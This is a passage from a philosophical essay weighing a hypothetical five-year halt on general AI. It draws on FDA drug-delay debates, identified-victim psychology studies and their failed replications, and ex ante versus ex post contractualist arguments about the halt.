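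The four people named in the act's title made it easy to see why patients wanted access to more drugs, but their illnesses did not show that the FDA was keeping those drugs from them. Similarly, the illnesses of the people discussed in the debate over general AI do not show that a halt would cause their deaths.

### The two mistakes with general AI

A government deciding whether to allow general AI could also make either mistake. It could permit a system that causes a catastrophe, or halt work that would have turned out to be safe and useful. The five-year halt resembles a delayed drug, which is why accelerationists have adopted Tabarrok's phrase.

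The phrase fits the AI case less well, because Tabarrok's complaint is that people forget the victims of delay, and opponents of slowing AI mention them constantly. The people a halt would save are harder to picture. After thalidomide, Americans could see the children it had harmed in Germany, but no country could learn from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. And if a halt worked, its critics could say there had never been any danger.

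Officials deciding whether to restrict general AI could face the opposite pressure from drug regulators. An FDA reviewer may delay a drug because she fears blame from the parents of a child it harms. An official who imposed a halt on general AI would face the relatives of people who died during it, who could wonder whether general AI would have brought a cure. The official could not point to anyone she had saved. If officials respond to blame as Klein and Tabarrok describe, they may be too slow to restrict general AI, even though they are too slow to approve drugs.

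The patients who died because of a halt would still be harder to count than the victims of the timolol delay. Timolol existed, and researchers had measured its effect in a trial. Gieringer could also use 27 years of falling death rates, but general AI has no record of cures from which to make a similar estimate.

The public can name victims of AI that is already on sale. In September 2025 Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about their sons, aged 16 and 14, who had died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots. Both parents hold the companies responsible and want stronger protections for children. As with thalidomide, the visible victims strengthen the case for restriction. Nobody can identify the people who might lose from restriction, such as lonely teenagers whom a chatbot would have helped.

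The families' testimony is a good argument for rules on children's use of chatbots, but it has little bearing on the five-year halt. The halt would leave existing chatbots on sale, and such rules would not delay any cure. The testimony may still matter indirectly, because someone who learns that companies sold a product without adequate safeguards has some reason to doubt their assurances about more powerful systems.

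Drugs also differ from general AI in who bears the risk. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. Gieringer relied on this when he proposed letting companies sell unapproved drugs with clear warnings, so that the casualties would generally be people who had known the risks. Some drugs do harm others. Thalidomide harmed children whose mothers had taken it, and Gieringer accepts that antibiotics might need stricter rules because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. An AI catastrophe would kill people who never agreed to the risk, including people who wanted the halt. The Abigail Alliance wanted dying patients to be able to accept the dangers of experimental drugs for themselves, but no patient could accept the risk of an AI catastrophe without exposing everyone else to it.

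Klein and Tabarrok also suggest that delay may be the worse mistake because bad approvals tend to get corrected. Patients fall ill, they or their families complain, and the drug comes off the market, whereas a harmful delay can last for years without anyone complaining. This argument is good for drugs and fairly good for chatbots, since families' complaints have already drawn Congress's attention. But nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone. The five-year halt would at least end on a known date, though too late for patients who died in the meantime.

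## What experiments show about sympathy for identified victims

In their account of the FDA, Klein and Tabarrok assume that the public cares more about one boy in a hospital bed than about patients it will never hear of. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1990s. Their early experiments, most of them small, supported it, but many of the larger ones since 2018 have not.

Jenni and Loewenstein tested four reasons why people might respond more to someone like Schelling's girl than to the hospitals' patients. An identified victim is more vivid. She is certain to suffer unless someone helps, while a statistical death is only probable. People judge her case ex post, when the accident has happened and there may be someone to blame, but they judge statistical deaths ex ante, before anyone knows who will be harmed. She is also the only member of the group at risk, so her death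 would be the loss of the whole group. Only this last difference had much effect in their experiments. People cared more about a given number of deaths when those deaths were a large share of the group at risk.

### A victim nobody has described

Small and Loewenstein doubted that group size was the whole explanation. A name or photograph also tells people something about the victim, and they may respond to that information rather than to the identification itself. So the researchers kept the information the same and varied only whether it was already settled who the victim was.

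In one experiment, 76 students each received $10 in tokens, and half of them then lost the money by drawing a card. Each student who kept the money could give some to a student who had lost it, identified only by a number. Some drew the recipient's number from a bag before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, while the others gave $2.12.

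The second experiment used a real charity, Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for needy families. The researchers paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 each to fill in a survey, then handed them a letter from the charity describing four families. In one version the charity had already chosen which of them would get the next house, and in the other it had yet to choose. Neither version revealed which family would get it. People gave $2.93 on average if the charity had chosen and $2.33 if it had not. The share who gave anything was 69.5% and 56.9% respectively.

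These results are shakier than they look. If determinacy made no difference, gaps this large would turn up by chance about 2% of the time in the first experiment and 5% in the second, and 5% is the usual cutoff for statistical significance. In the first experiment, everyone in a session got the same version, so one generous group could account for part of the gap. To check whether people simply trust a charity more once it has picked a family, Small and Loewenstein asked 42 other students, who rated the two versions about equally on trust. But those students also reported about the same sympathy for the family in both versions, so the experiments don't show why people gave more.

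Even if the effect is real, it may add little sympathy for the patients in the five-year halt, because it is not yet determined which of them general AI would cure. They resemble the family that Habitat had yet to choose in this respect.

### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, told 247 students in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight, giving the children names and faces. The children needed a new drug to survive. It would cost 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) in total, whether for one child or eight, and either all of them would get it or none would. Students then said how much they would give. The table shows the average offer in shekels.

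| What students knew | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the child or children were sick | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Personal details made almost no difference to what students offered the group. For the single child, only the version with a photograph drew offers that were clearly higher, statistically, than those for a child without any details. The averages are rough, since each comes from about 30 students whose offers varied greatly. Offers fell by almost half when students were told only the child's age, a drop that is hard to explain and was probably chance.

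A second experiment, with 112 students, produced the same pattern. In a third, 78 students could donate the ten shekels they had earned for taking part and add more of their own money. On average, they gave 6.37 shekels to one child identified by name and photograph, and 3.22 to a group of eight children identified the same way. This preference for one victim over several is called singularity.

Kogut and Ritov attribute the effect to emotion, arguing that people form a single coherent impression of a person but not of a group, and so feel more for the person. In the second experiment, students who saw the single photographed child rated themselves 5.3 out of 7 for feeling worried, upset and sad, compared with 4.0 for a single unidentified child and 4.4 for either group. Ratings of sympathy and compassion hardly differed. The students may therefore have given partly to relieve their own discomfort,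 a possibility the researchers leave open. They also warn that all the victims in their study were attractive young children from the students' own society.

A 1990 study by the physician Donald Redelmeier and the psychologist Amos Tversky bears more directly on medical policy. They reported that doctors were more likely to order an extra test when they considered one patient than when they considered a group of patients. A doctor treating one patient and an official setting rules for all similar patients might therefore reach different conclusions from the same facts. A halt on general AI would apply to everyone, like the official's rules, but many people will judge it by thinking of one patient they know.

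### A girl from Mali

The best-known experiments on the effect are in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). The researchers paid people around a Pennsylvania university $5 to complete a survey about technology, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl from Mali. The other had statistics, including three million children in Malawi short of food and 11 million Ethiopians in need of immediate help. In the first of four studies, with 121 people, participants gave an average of $2.83 in response to the letter about Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics.

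The main aim was to see whether thinking about the difference would remove it. Half of the 121 people first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave Rokia only $1.36. They gave the statistical victims $1.26, about as much as people who had not read the lesson gave them. In a second study of 99 people, it did not matter whether the lesson said that people give more to individuals or less to statistical victims.

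In the third study, 159 people saw an appeal with Rokia's story, the statistics, or both. They gave an average of $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistics, and $1.43 for both together, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut donations by 40%. In the fourth study, 165 people either did arithmetic or described their feelings about words such as "baby" before reading an appeal. Those who had done arithmetic gave Rokia about half as much as those who had described their feelings. The choice of task made no difference to what people gave to the statistical victims.

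Small and colleagues conclude that careful thought weakens sympathy for an individual without creating any for statistical victims. If this applies to AI, telling legislators about the identified-victim effect might make them care less about dying patients and no more about the victims of an AI catastrophe. But the evidence that sympathy drives the effect is mixed. In the first study, people who saw Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who saw the statistics. Feelings and donations were more strongly correlated among people who saw Rokia without the lesson (0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but with about 30 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance.

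### Insensitivity to numbers

When there was no photograph, the Jerusalem students offered roughly as much to save one child as to save eight. This insensitivity to numbers differs from favoring identified victims, because someone could treat named and unnamed victims alike and still give no more for eight lives than for one.

Some researchers make the stronger claim that people care less as the number of victims grows, an effect they call compassion fade. In *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples and 13,259 people, larger groups of victims tended to get less help. Other recent experiments had the opposite result.

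People can also judge lives by proportion. *Numbing or sensitization*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, describes a 1997 study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in which people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. Ziano's team repeated the experiments with 4,799 people, and critics of the identified-victim effect cite their work as a reason for caution about the 1997 finding too.

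If people do think in proportions, how a halt is described could matter more than any photograph. The stipulated numbers fit two descriptions of its effect on each group. An AI catastrophe that kills everyone kills 100% of the group at risk, so a supporter can call the halt a measure to protect every living person, while an opponent can call it a change of one percentage point. The patients' side can say that the halt removes a possible cure from everyone who will otherwise die within five years, or that two in every hundred of them will die because of it.

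### Larger samples, smaller effects

In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 comparisons between identified and unidentified victims. The average correlation between identifying a victim and the help she received was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. In the Rokia studies, where people could give up to $5, that would be a difference of about 20 cents. The first of those studies found a difference of $1.66. Comparisons with a single identified victim averaged 0.10, and those with an identified group averaged slightly below zero, which fits Kogut and Ritov's claim about singularity.

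Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed the same comparisons. Journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds something striking, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Lee and Feeley had checked for this bias and found little reason for concern. Maier and colleagues used different methods and found moderate evidence of it. After they corrected for the bias, the average correlation fell to 0.002, which would add less than one cent to a $5 donation. The data were about 15 times as probable if the effect did not exist as if it did.

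The effect could still be real in some circumstances, even though the average is near zero. Lee and Feeley's results varied more than chance would explain, and positive effects for single victims partly cancelled negative ones for groups. Their analysis also included the people in the Rokia study who had read the lesson meant to remove the effect. But the evidence that the effect exists in some circumstances comes largely from small studies, which publication bias distorts most. The largest study in the collection had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

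Maier and colleagues also repeated two of the Rokia studies, using hypothetical donations, and found no sign of the effect. They estimated that identification explained none of the variation in giving, with an upper limit of 0.3%, according to the page on *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's public record of replications. FORRT lists no other attempt to repeat the Rokia experiments and no attempt to repeat the work of Maier and colleagues, though it warns that a missing record is not evidence either way.

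Majumder and colleagues (2024) then tried to repeat Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 2,003 Americans, 1,835 of whom met conditions set in advance. They used the same story of one sick child or eight, with slightly blurred copies of the original photographs and American names. Participants imagined that they had earned $5 and said how much they would donate. The average was about $3 whether there was one child or eight, and whether or not the children had names and faces. The photographs did not make people more distressed either. The similar offers for one child and eight suggest that insensitivity to numbers is the more reliable finding.

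In some versions, the researchers said the children were American or Russian, and people offered less to the Russian children than to the American children or to children about whom they knew nothing. So identification can reduce help if it shows that the victim is an outsider. A patient who testifies before Congress has a nationality, an accent, and perhaps a political party, and some of the audience may care less about her than about patients in general.

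The psychologist Gilad Feldman worked on both replications. He writes that he at first hoped to find a solid effect, but the evidence changed his mind. In a signed review of another team's manuscript, he lists fifteen recent mixed or null results, most from outside his group. Moche and Västfjäll (2021) found no overall effect of identifying victims in three studies with 1,508 people. Vu and colleagues (2024) found in two experiments with 3,671 people that identifying a recipient did not make people more altruistic. Some of the studies on his list also contradict compassion fade. In one, by Hagman and colleagues (2022), participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one.

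### Replies from the defenders

Researchers who still believe in the effect tend to say that it depends on the circumstances. The team whose manuscript Feldman reviewed granted that it depends heavily on context and had recently failed to replicate, but maintained that victims generally benefit from being identified. Feldman replied that they cited the classic studies but too few recent ones. He also complained that researchers fail to separate whether a victim is identified from how many victims there are.

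One objection to the replications is that they used imaginary money. O'Connor, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out that what people say they would do often fails to predict what they do, including when they donate. People may all be generous with imaginary dollars, which would hide a difference that would appear with real money. The studies in Lee and Feeley's collection that measured real gifts did show a somewhat larger average effect, 0.08.

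But Kogut and Ritov's first two experiments also used imaginary money, and the effect appeared there. Studies using real money have not reliably found it. Moche and colleagues (2022) found signs that Swedes were willing to give more to a single victim, but no sign that they actually did. According to UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, a review of research on giving concluded that the effect had failed in field experiments, which involve real donors, and in a registered report, a study whose design a journal accepts before anyone collects the data.

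A related objection is that some people might have offered more than $5 to a single photographed child if they could. In one of Majumder and colleagues' conditions, about 36% of people offered the $5 maximum, whereas the Jerusalem students could name any sum. This is a fair criticism of the donation figures, but it doesn't explain why distress, which the researchers measured on the original seven-point scale, did not rise either.

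Defenders of the original finding can also object that Majumder and colleagues recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay and may skim questions because they see many similar ones. The original participants were Israeli students looking at Israeli children. Majumder and colleagues answer that results from Mechanical Turk usually resemble those from representative American samples, and that an effect found only among particular students with particular photographs would have little general importance. I think the second point is enough if the aim is to predict how a public responds to AI policy, since a public is more like the American sample than like one university's undergraduates.

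None of this evidence bears on Small and Loewenstein's finding about victims who have already been determined but not described. Lee and Feeley excluded that study from their meta-analysis because they did not count its recipients as victims in the sense they needed, and the two replications tested names and photographs. So the effect that philosophers discuss most, a preference for Alice simply because it is already fixed that she will die, rests on two modest experiments that the recent failed replications neither support nor refute.

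### From donations to a halt

A person who answers a question about a five-year halt is choosing who bears a risk, mostly among strangers, and gives nothing away herself. In that respect her answer resembles a hypothetical donation more than a real one. The use of imaginary money in the replications therefore makes them less informative about charity, but not about opinions on AI.

A legislator will often hear about both dying patients and the possible victims of a catastrophe. In the Rokia experiments, people showed less sympathy for one girl when her story came with statistics. The legislator is in a similar position, at least if she has the numbers in front of her. If she hears only from a patient on the day of the vote, her situation is closer to the one in which Rokia received the most donations.

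Two of the null results on Feldman's list involve outcomes closer to policy than donations are. Hart and colleagues (2018) asked about support for policies as well as donations, and in two studies found no significant difference between appeals featuring one victim and appeals featuring a group. Byrd and Białek (2021) found no strong evidence that identifying victims made people more likely to follow public health recommendations. Following public health advice resembles accepting a halt in that people give something up now to prevent harm to people nobody can name yet, although during an epidemic some victims are already in the hospital.

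Even if identification has no effect on someone who has read an appeal, it may affect which appeals people read. Every participant in these experiments received a letter or a story and had some reason to look at it. In 1987, television networks showed Jessica McClure's rescue live but did not show the children who lacked preventive care. Suppose one viewer in a thousand sends $20 to a cause after hearing about it. A cause that reaches 35 million people will raise $700,000, and one that reaches 35,000 will raise $700, even if viewers care equally about both. Experiments that hold attention fixed can't detect this effect. It could matter a good deal for AI, because a story like that of Amodei's father spreads more easily than news of a one-point change in the probability of a catastrophe.

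Patients also have advantages that do not depend on sympathy. They can organize, as ACT UP did, and their families can blame an official who imposed a halt. The failed replications weaken the prediction that people will favor patients merely because they can see them, but patients may still have more influence than statistical victims.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare a world with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80% of people, and one in which it kills everyone. Most thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying was greater than the difference between 80% and everyone dying. More of them treated extinction as uniquely bad when prompted to think about the long-term consequences.

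If only living people count, the majority was right, so their answer need not be another case of insensitivity to numbers. With 8 billion people alive, the deaths of the first 80% would be 6.4 billion and the deaths of the remaining 20% would be 1.6 billion. These participants seem to have been thinking about the people who would die, much as they would think about the victims of any disaster. The survey suggests that people can tell very large losses apart when they see them side by side, but it doesn't show how they would weigh a small reduction in the chance of such a loss against a patient's small chance of a cure.

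No published experiment appears to have varied the visibility of victims and then asked people about AI policy or extinction risk, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the five-year halt to all participants with the same four numbers, then show one group a photograph of a man with a fatal diagnosis, another a photograph of a healthy child who would die in the catastrophe, and a third no photograph. If visibility matters, the man's photograph should lower support for the halt and the child's should raise it. If the child's photograph had less effect than the man's, that might be because she is in no more danger than anyone else, including the participants, and people respond to concentrated risk, the one factor that made much difference in Jenni and Loewenstein's 1997 experiments.

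## Comparing each person's own chances

The participants in Jenni and Loewenstein's experiments cared more about deaths when the risk fell on a small group. Contractualism, a moral theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in 1982 and developed in a 1998 book, gives a reason for this, though an economist might call it a mistake because the number of deaths is the same either way. The theory starts from the idea that we should be able to justify what we do to each person it affects.

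On Scanlon's test, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. A person can object to a principle only because of what it does to her, not on behalf of a crowd or because the world as a whole would go worse. Her objection also fails if every alternative would burden someone else much more. A policymaker applying the test should find the largest complaint that any one person could raise against each option and pick the option whose largest complaint is smallest.

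Contractualists do not add up different people's complaints, a restriction known as the ban on aggregation. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with Ann, who will die unless she gets treatment that would use up the means to spare other people a mild headache. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being, must admit that enough headaches would outweigh Ann's life. A contractualist saves Ann however many headaches there are, because nobody with a headache has a complaint anywhere near as strong as hers, and no one suffers all the headaches together.

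### Chances and outcomes

Ann is certain to die without treatment, but a government deciding on a halt knows only people's chances. Contractualists disagree about what a person's complaint should rest on in such cases. Ex ante contractualists base it on how the policy affects the person's chances before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post contractualists base it on what the policy ends up doing to someone.

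Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version, on which a person's complaint is the harm she might suffer multiplied by her own chance of suffering it. In his main example, a million children will die of a virus unless they get one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. The risky vaccine gives each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise a full recovery, so about a thousand will die.

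Rüger scores full health at 10, death at 0 and life with a paralyzed leg at 8, which gives each child an expected score of 8 with the safe vaccine and 9.99 with the risky one. A parent who wanted only what was best for their child would therefore choose the risky vaccine. Since this is true for every child, Frick thinks the government may choose it too. Afterwards it can tell each family that it did what was best for their child, given what anyone knew at the time. On the ex post version, the government would have to choose the safe vaccine, because some child will almost certainly die of the risky one, and death is worse than a paralyzed leg.

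### One trapped miner

Frick also describes a version of the collapsed mine case. Gareth is trapped and will almost certainly die unless the owners spend all their money on a rescue. They could instead spend it on making the mine safer, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of the 100 other workers. They can expect the safety work to save two lives and the rescue to save one.

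Suppose that only one other miner, Bob, worked there. The owners would have to choose between saving Gareth from near-certain death and lowering Bob's risk by 2 percentage points. Bob's complaint is about one-fiftieth the size of Gareth's, and almost everyone would rescue Gareth. Adding back the other 99 miners doesn't change Bob's risk, and each of them has a complaint as small as his. Since a contractualist can't add these complaints together, Gareth's is still the largest, and the owners should rescue him even though they can expect one more death.

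This argument favors Gareth because his risk is concentrated, whether or not anyone knows his name or face. Rüger similarly says that the argument supports identified people only when they happen to have the strongest claim.

The argument also favors rescuing Gareth however many other miners are put at risk. With 1,000 other miners, the rescue would lead to about 20 deaths, and with a million, about 20,000, yet each miner's complaint would be no bigger than Bob's. Frick concedes that at some point the owners should let Gareth die. He thinks that contractualism captures only part of what makes an act right, and that a much greater loss of life can override it. Rüger finds this ad hoc, because a theory doesn't tell us much if its defenders turn to other principles whenever they dislike its answer. Frick's concession also weakens what anyone can conclude from the theory about AI, since he could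 support a halt because of the number of lives at risk, even if a patient has the largest complaint against it. John (2014) reaches a similar view from public health in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, concluding that ex ante contractualism identifies important considerations even if it can't be a complete ethics of risk.

### The five-year halt, person by person

Under the five-year halt, a patient loses her 2% chance of a cure, so her complaint is 2% of a full complaint against death. The 1-point fall in catastrophe risk protects at most the short time she has left, which is almost no benefit to her, because with the halt in place she will die within five years.

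Without a halt, a healthy person's risk of dying in a catastrophe is 1 percentage point higher, so her complaint against not halting is 1% as strong as a full complaint against death. She might also fall ill and need the cure, but only about 3.9% of people will die in the next five years, and 2% of that is less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is small enough to ignore here.

The patient's complaint is twice as large as the healthy person's, so on Frick's theory the government should not impose the halt, even though healthy people far outnumber patients.

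This result reverses if the chance of a cure falls below 1%. On the invented estimates for a world where Amodei is largely right about medicine, a patient loses a 23% chance of a cure, and her complaint is 23 times as strong as the healthy person's. If his critics are largely right, she loses a 0.3% chance, and her complaint is less than a third as strong as the healthy person's. So to decide about the halt, a contractualist needs a view on how quickly trials can finish, how much general AI would add to narrow AI, and how dangerous general AI is. If the halt lowered the risk of catastrophe by 3 points, losing a 2% chance of a cure would no longer be enough to justify rejecting it.

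An average chance of 2% may also understate the case against the halt, because under the theory the largest complaint decides. Suppose most patients have a 0.3% chance of a cure, but a few have a disease that general AI would be unusually good at treating and stand a 10% chance. Their complaint against the halt is ten times as strong as the healthy person's complaint against going ahead. A halt would pass this test only if no patient lost more than a 1% chance of a cure. That condition might rule out a halt even if the critics of AI medicine were right about almost every disease.

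Better narrow medical tools would help, because they would cure some patients who would otherwise need general AI, and so reduce what patients lose by waiting. Shortening the halt would not help if it reduced the benefit and the harm in the same proportion.

### Everyone bears the whole risk

If a catastrophe that would kill everyone becomes 1 percentage point more likely, each living person becomes 1 point more likely to die in it, however many people there are. So although the patient may resemble Gareth, the rest of humanity is not like the other miners, who each face only a tiny risk.

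Each person's risk can be tiny even when the number of deaths is certain. Rüger's doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution* (Rüger, 2020), discusses a case from the philosopher Joe Horton in which a villain will either cut off one man's hand or kill ten people picked at random from ten billion. Each of the ten billion has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being picked, so on the ex ante version the one man has the largest complaint, and ten people should die to save his hand. Likewise, if an AI accident were going to kill ten random people, a patient with a one-in-a-million chance of a cure would outweigh them. This is probably the worst result of the ex ante version, but it doesn't arise in the AI catastrophe.

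Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, describes a case closer to that of AI. A gas that would avert a disaster has a one in 40 million chance of turning toxic, in which case it would kill all 40 million Californians. Each Californian's complaint is trivial, because people accept a risk that small whenever they cross a road. An AI catastrophe is similar in that everyone faces the same outcome, but a one-percentage-point change in its risk is 400,000 times as large as the risk from the gas.

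The patient also differs from Gareth. A rescue would almost certainly save him, whereas letting work on general AI continue would have a one in fifty chance of saving her. Her complaint is only twice as large as anyone else's, while Gareth's was about 50 times as large.

Someone might argue that the patient deserves priority anyway because she is much closer to death than a healthy person. Norman Daniels, one of the editors of *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, argues that concentrated risk matters morally in itself. Żuradzki reads this as a rule that we have an extra reason to help people with the lowest chances of survival. Under that rule, even a patient with a 0.5% chance of a cure might take priority over a healthy person.

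Żuradzki replies with a case in which five men will all die unless a rescuer acts. The rescuer can save Anthony, or can save one of the other four without knowing which. If chances of survival are a good that we should share out fairly, it is better to give four men a 25% chance each than to give Anthony certain survival. So the rule can count against an identified person. This is a good objection to using the rule to defend favoring identified victims in general, but it doesn't show that being close to death is irrelevant.

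### A patient of 80 and a child of 5

So far we have counted every death as equally bad. But a healthy child has more to lose than a very old patient, and we can multiply losses by chances just as well if we measure the losses in years of life. Suppose, to use round numbers, that a cure would give an 80-year-old patient another 8 years, and that a healthy 5-year-old would live another 75 without a catastrophe.

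| Person | Objects to | Chance at stake | Years at stake | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 80 | The halt | 2% | 8 | 0.16 years |
| Patient aged 40 | The halt | 2% | 40 | 0.80 years |
| Patient aged 5 | The halt | 2% | 75 | 1.50 years |
| Healthy child aged 5 | No halt | 1% | 75 | 0.75 years |

The 80-year-old loses about two months of expected life if there is a halt, and the healthy child loses nine months if there isn't. The child's complaint is almost five times as large, so the halt is justified between these two people. The old woman's complaint would be larger only if her chance of a cure were above 9%. She might reply that her eight years are all she has and that losing everything is equally bad at any age, but that would take us back to counting deaths.

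Counting years is not enough to justify the halt, however, because some patients have more to lose than the 80-year-old. A dying child of 5 loses twice as much from the halt as a healthy child loses without it. Anyone who would gain more than 37.5 years from a cure also has a larger complaint than the healthy child. Counting years therefore removes the objections of older patients but leaves those of dying children and most young adults. Their objections are stronger if the catastrophe would come late. If it came in twenty years, the healthy child would lose 55 years instead of 75, and her expected loss would be about six and a half months.

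### What the government happens to know

The ex ante version depends heavily on what people know when they choose. Rüger criticizes it for this by adding another vaccine to the choice between the safe and risky ones. This vaccine kills 1,000 children with a particular genotype and cures everyone else. If doctors know which children have the genotype, Frick would forbid it, since it would certainly kill those children, while with the safe vaccine they would lose only the use of a leg. But suppose the doctors test every child and then a computer failure makes it impossible to match the results to names. Now each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of the 1,000, so Frick would allow it. The same children die in both cases, and Rüger can't see why a computer failure should make it acceptable to let them die.

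The halt has the same problem. If nobody had any information about their own health, each person would have less than a 0.1% chance of being someone whom general AI would have saved. Everyone would gain far more from the 1-point fall in catastrophe risk, so on Frick's theory the government ought to impose the halt. Once doctors gave people their diagnoses, the government ought not to impose it. Frick could answer that the government can honestly tell each person that the halt improved her own chances only in the world without diagnoses. That difference is real, but it seems strange to let so many lives depend on it.

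Rüger also argues that the theory allows the aggregation it is supposed to forbid. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box is ordinary glass and the other 25 are toughened. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 toughened ones, leaving those hostages with permanent but fairly minor scars. If you can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will tell you to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody, including the hostages, knows who is where. Rüger scores a scarred life at 9.5 out of 10. Each hostage's expected score is then about 9.52 if the villain scars 25 people and 9.62 if he kills one. So on the ex ante version you should let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box.

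With only ten hostages, the result would be different. Each would score 9.55 if the villain scarred nine people and 9.0 if he killed one, so you should save the person in the ordinary box. The injuries are the same as before, but fewer people might suffer them. Frick describes his view as counting the numbers without aggregating, because the number of hostages matters only by changing each hostage's own chances. Rüger thinks contractualists should be no happier with this than with adding up headaches.

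His charge doesn't apply to the comparison between a diagnosed patient and a healthy person, because the patient's 2% and the healthy person's 1% would be the same in a much smaller population. It does apply to the world without diagnoses, where each person's chance of losing a cure is small only because the healthy outnumber the dying. Contractualists want to exclude facts of that kind.

Żuradzki's criticism is more practical. Frick would treat the children as identified if a test for the genotype were simple and costless, and as unidentified if it were extremely expensive, which leaves out all the tests in between. His view also means that a laboratory could change which vaccine is right by finding a cheaper test, and that an official who preferred not to know could change it by not testing. Without a test, a woman who will develop pancreatic cancer in three years has the same small complaint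 against the halt as anyone else. If a cheap test revealed a tumor that was already growing, her complaint would become more than 20 times as large, though her body would be the same as before the test.

Żuradzki also asks what it takes to identify someone. A surname or an identity number seems too little to matter morally. If the test is seeing the person's face, he wonders whether seeing a finger would be enough. He thinks officials should not treat such information as a reason, especially if doing so means that more people die.

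Steuwer tries to keep the ex ante version while avoiding the trouble over tests. He bases complaints on what is already settled about a person, whether or not anyone knows it. A president could sincerely address "the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever he or she may be", because that is one real person. If a wheel will pick the victim at random tomorrow, there is nobody yet for the president to address. On this view, a woman with an undetected tumor already has the same complaint as the man with a fatal diagnosis, and a new test would not change it. A woman whose cancer will come from a random mutation next year has only the small complaint of someone who might fall ill.

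This is an improvement, though it means a vaccine can be right or wrong depending on whether its side effects come from genes or from chance. Steuwer accepts that because he thinks it is worse to doom someone than to give her a good chance that fails. His version does not change the healthy person's complaint. Since a catastrophe would kill everyone, no description picks out a smaller group that is more likely to die. So if his view changes anything about the halt, it strengthens the case against halting.

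### Judging by what happens

Critics of the ex ante version usually prefer to look at outcomes. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) retells a standard example from Sophia Reibetanz (1998). A hundred laborers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is sure to hit it. You can remove the mine, but doing so will give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each laborer has a 1% chance of the injury, so on the ex ante version your complaint is ten times as large as any of theirs, and you may leave the mine where it is. Reibetanz thinks this is plainly wrong, because we know that somebody will be maimed, and not knowing who is no reason to discount that person's complaint.

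Reibetanz gives the victim a full complaint only when it is certain that someone will be harmed. In *Risking life and limb*, Otsuka (2015) instead discounts the complaint by the chance that someone suffers the harm, so that a slight doubt makes only a slight difference. He also holds that each further death is as bad as the first, and Rüger points out that this makes the expected number of deaths decisive. To a contractualist, that looks like aggregation again. Rüger's thesis therefore proposes taking the strongest complaint anyone would have in each possible outcome and averaging these complaints, weighted by how likely the outcomes are.

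The two rules give opposite answers about the halt. Among millions of dying patients, it is nearly certain that general AI would have cured at least one, so on Rüger's rule the strongest complaint against the halt is nearly as strong as a complaint against certain death. Without the halt, there is only a 1% greater chance that anyone dies in a catastrophe, and the rule gives no extra weight to the fact that everyone else would die too. The complaint against the halt is therefore about 100 times stronger. It would still be much stronger if there were an even chance that general AI turned out to be useless for medicine, or if each patient's chance of a cure were a hundredth of 1%. Otsuka's version favors the halt, because many more people can be expected to die without it.

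Rüger accepts this kind of result. In one of his cases, a million people share a one-in-a-million risk of all dying together, and he would impose that risk to save one person's leg. He grants that others may find Otsuka's answer more natural. Under his rule, an AI catastrophe that kills everyone would be no worse, in terms of complaints, than an equally probable accident that kills one person. That seems a good reason to reject the rule, at least for policy on extinction.

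Steuwer has another objection to looking at outcomes. In Steuwer's example, a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a chemical that neutralizes it gives each person a one in 40 million risk of death. There is a 63% chance that someone in the state dies, but only about a 1% chance that someone in a county of 450,000 people does. So the state might have to forbid what every county could allow, although each resident's risk is the same. The patients' complaint against the halt grows with their number in the same way. One patient has a 2% chance of losing a cure. Among 50 patients with independent chances, there is a 64% chance that at least one loses a cure, and among millions it is practically certain. Yet each patient's own chance is still 2%. Frick argues that the ex post version adds up complaints too, across the different ways things could turn out.

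Both versions of contractualism seem open to objection. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, presents the choice between them as a dilemma. If people may object to actual outcomes, the risks in most public policy become hard to justify, since even road building and vaccination kill some people. If they may object only to their prospects, it is unclear how the theory differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante version, which considers only prospects, can't explain why we should compensate people harmed by a permitted risk. Under the halt, a government that wanted to pay compensation could not tell which bereaved families to give it to.

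### Judging a policy stage by stage

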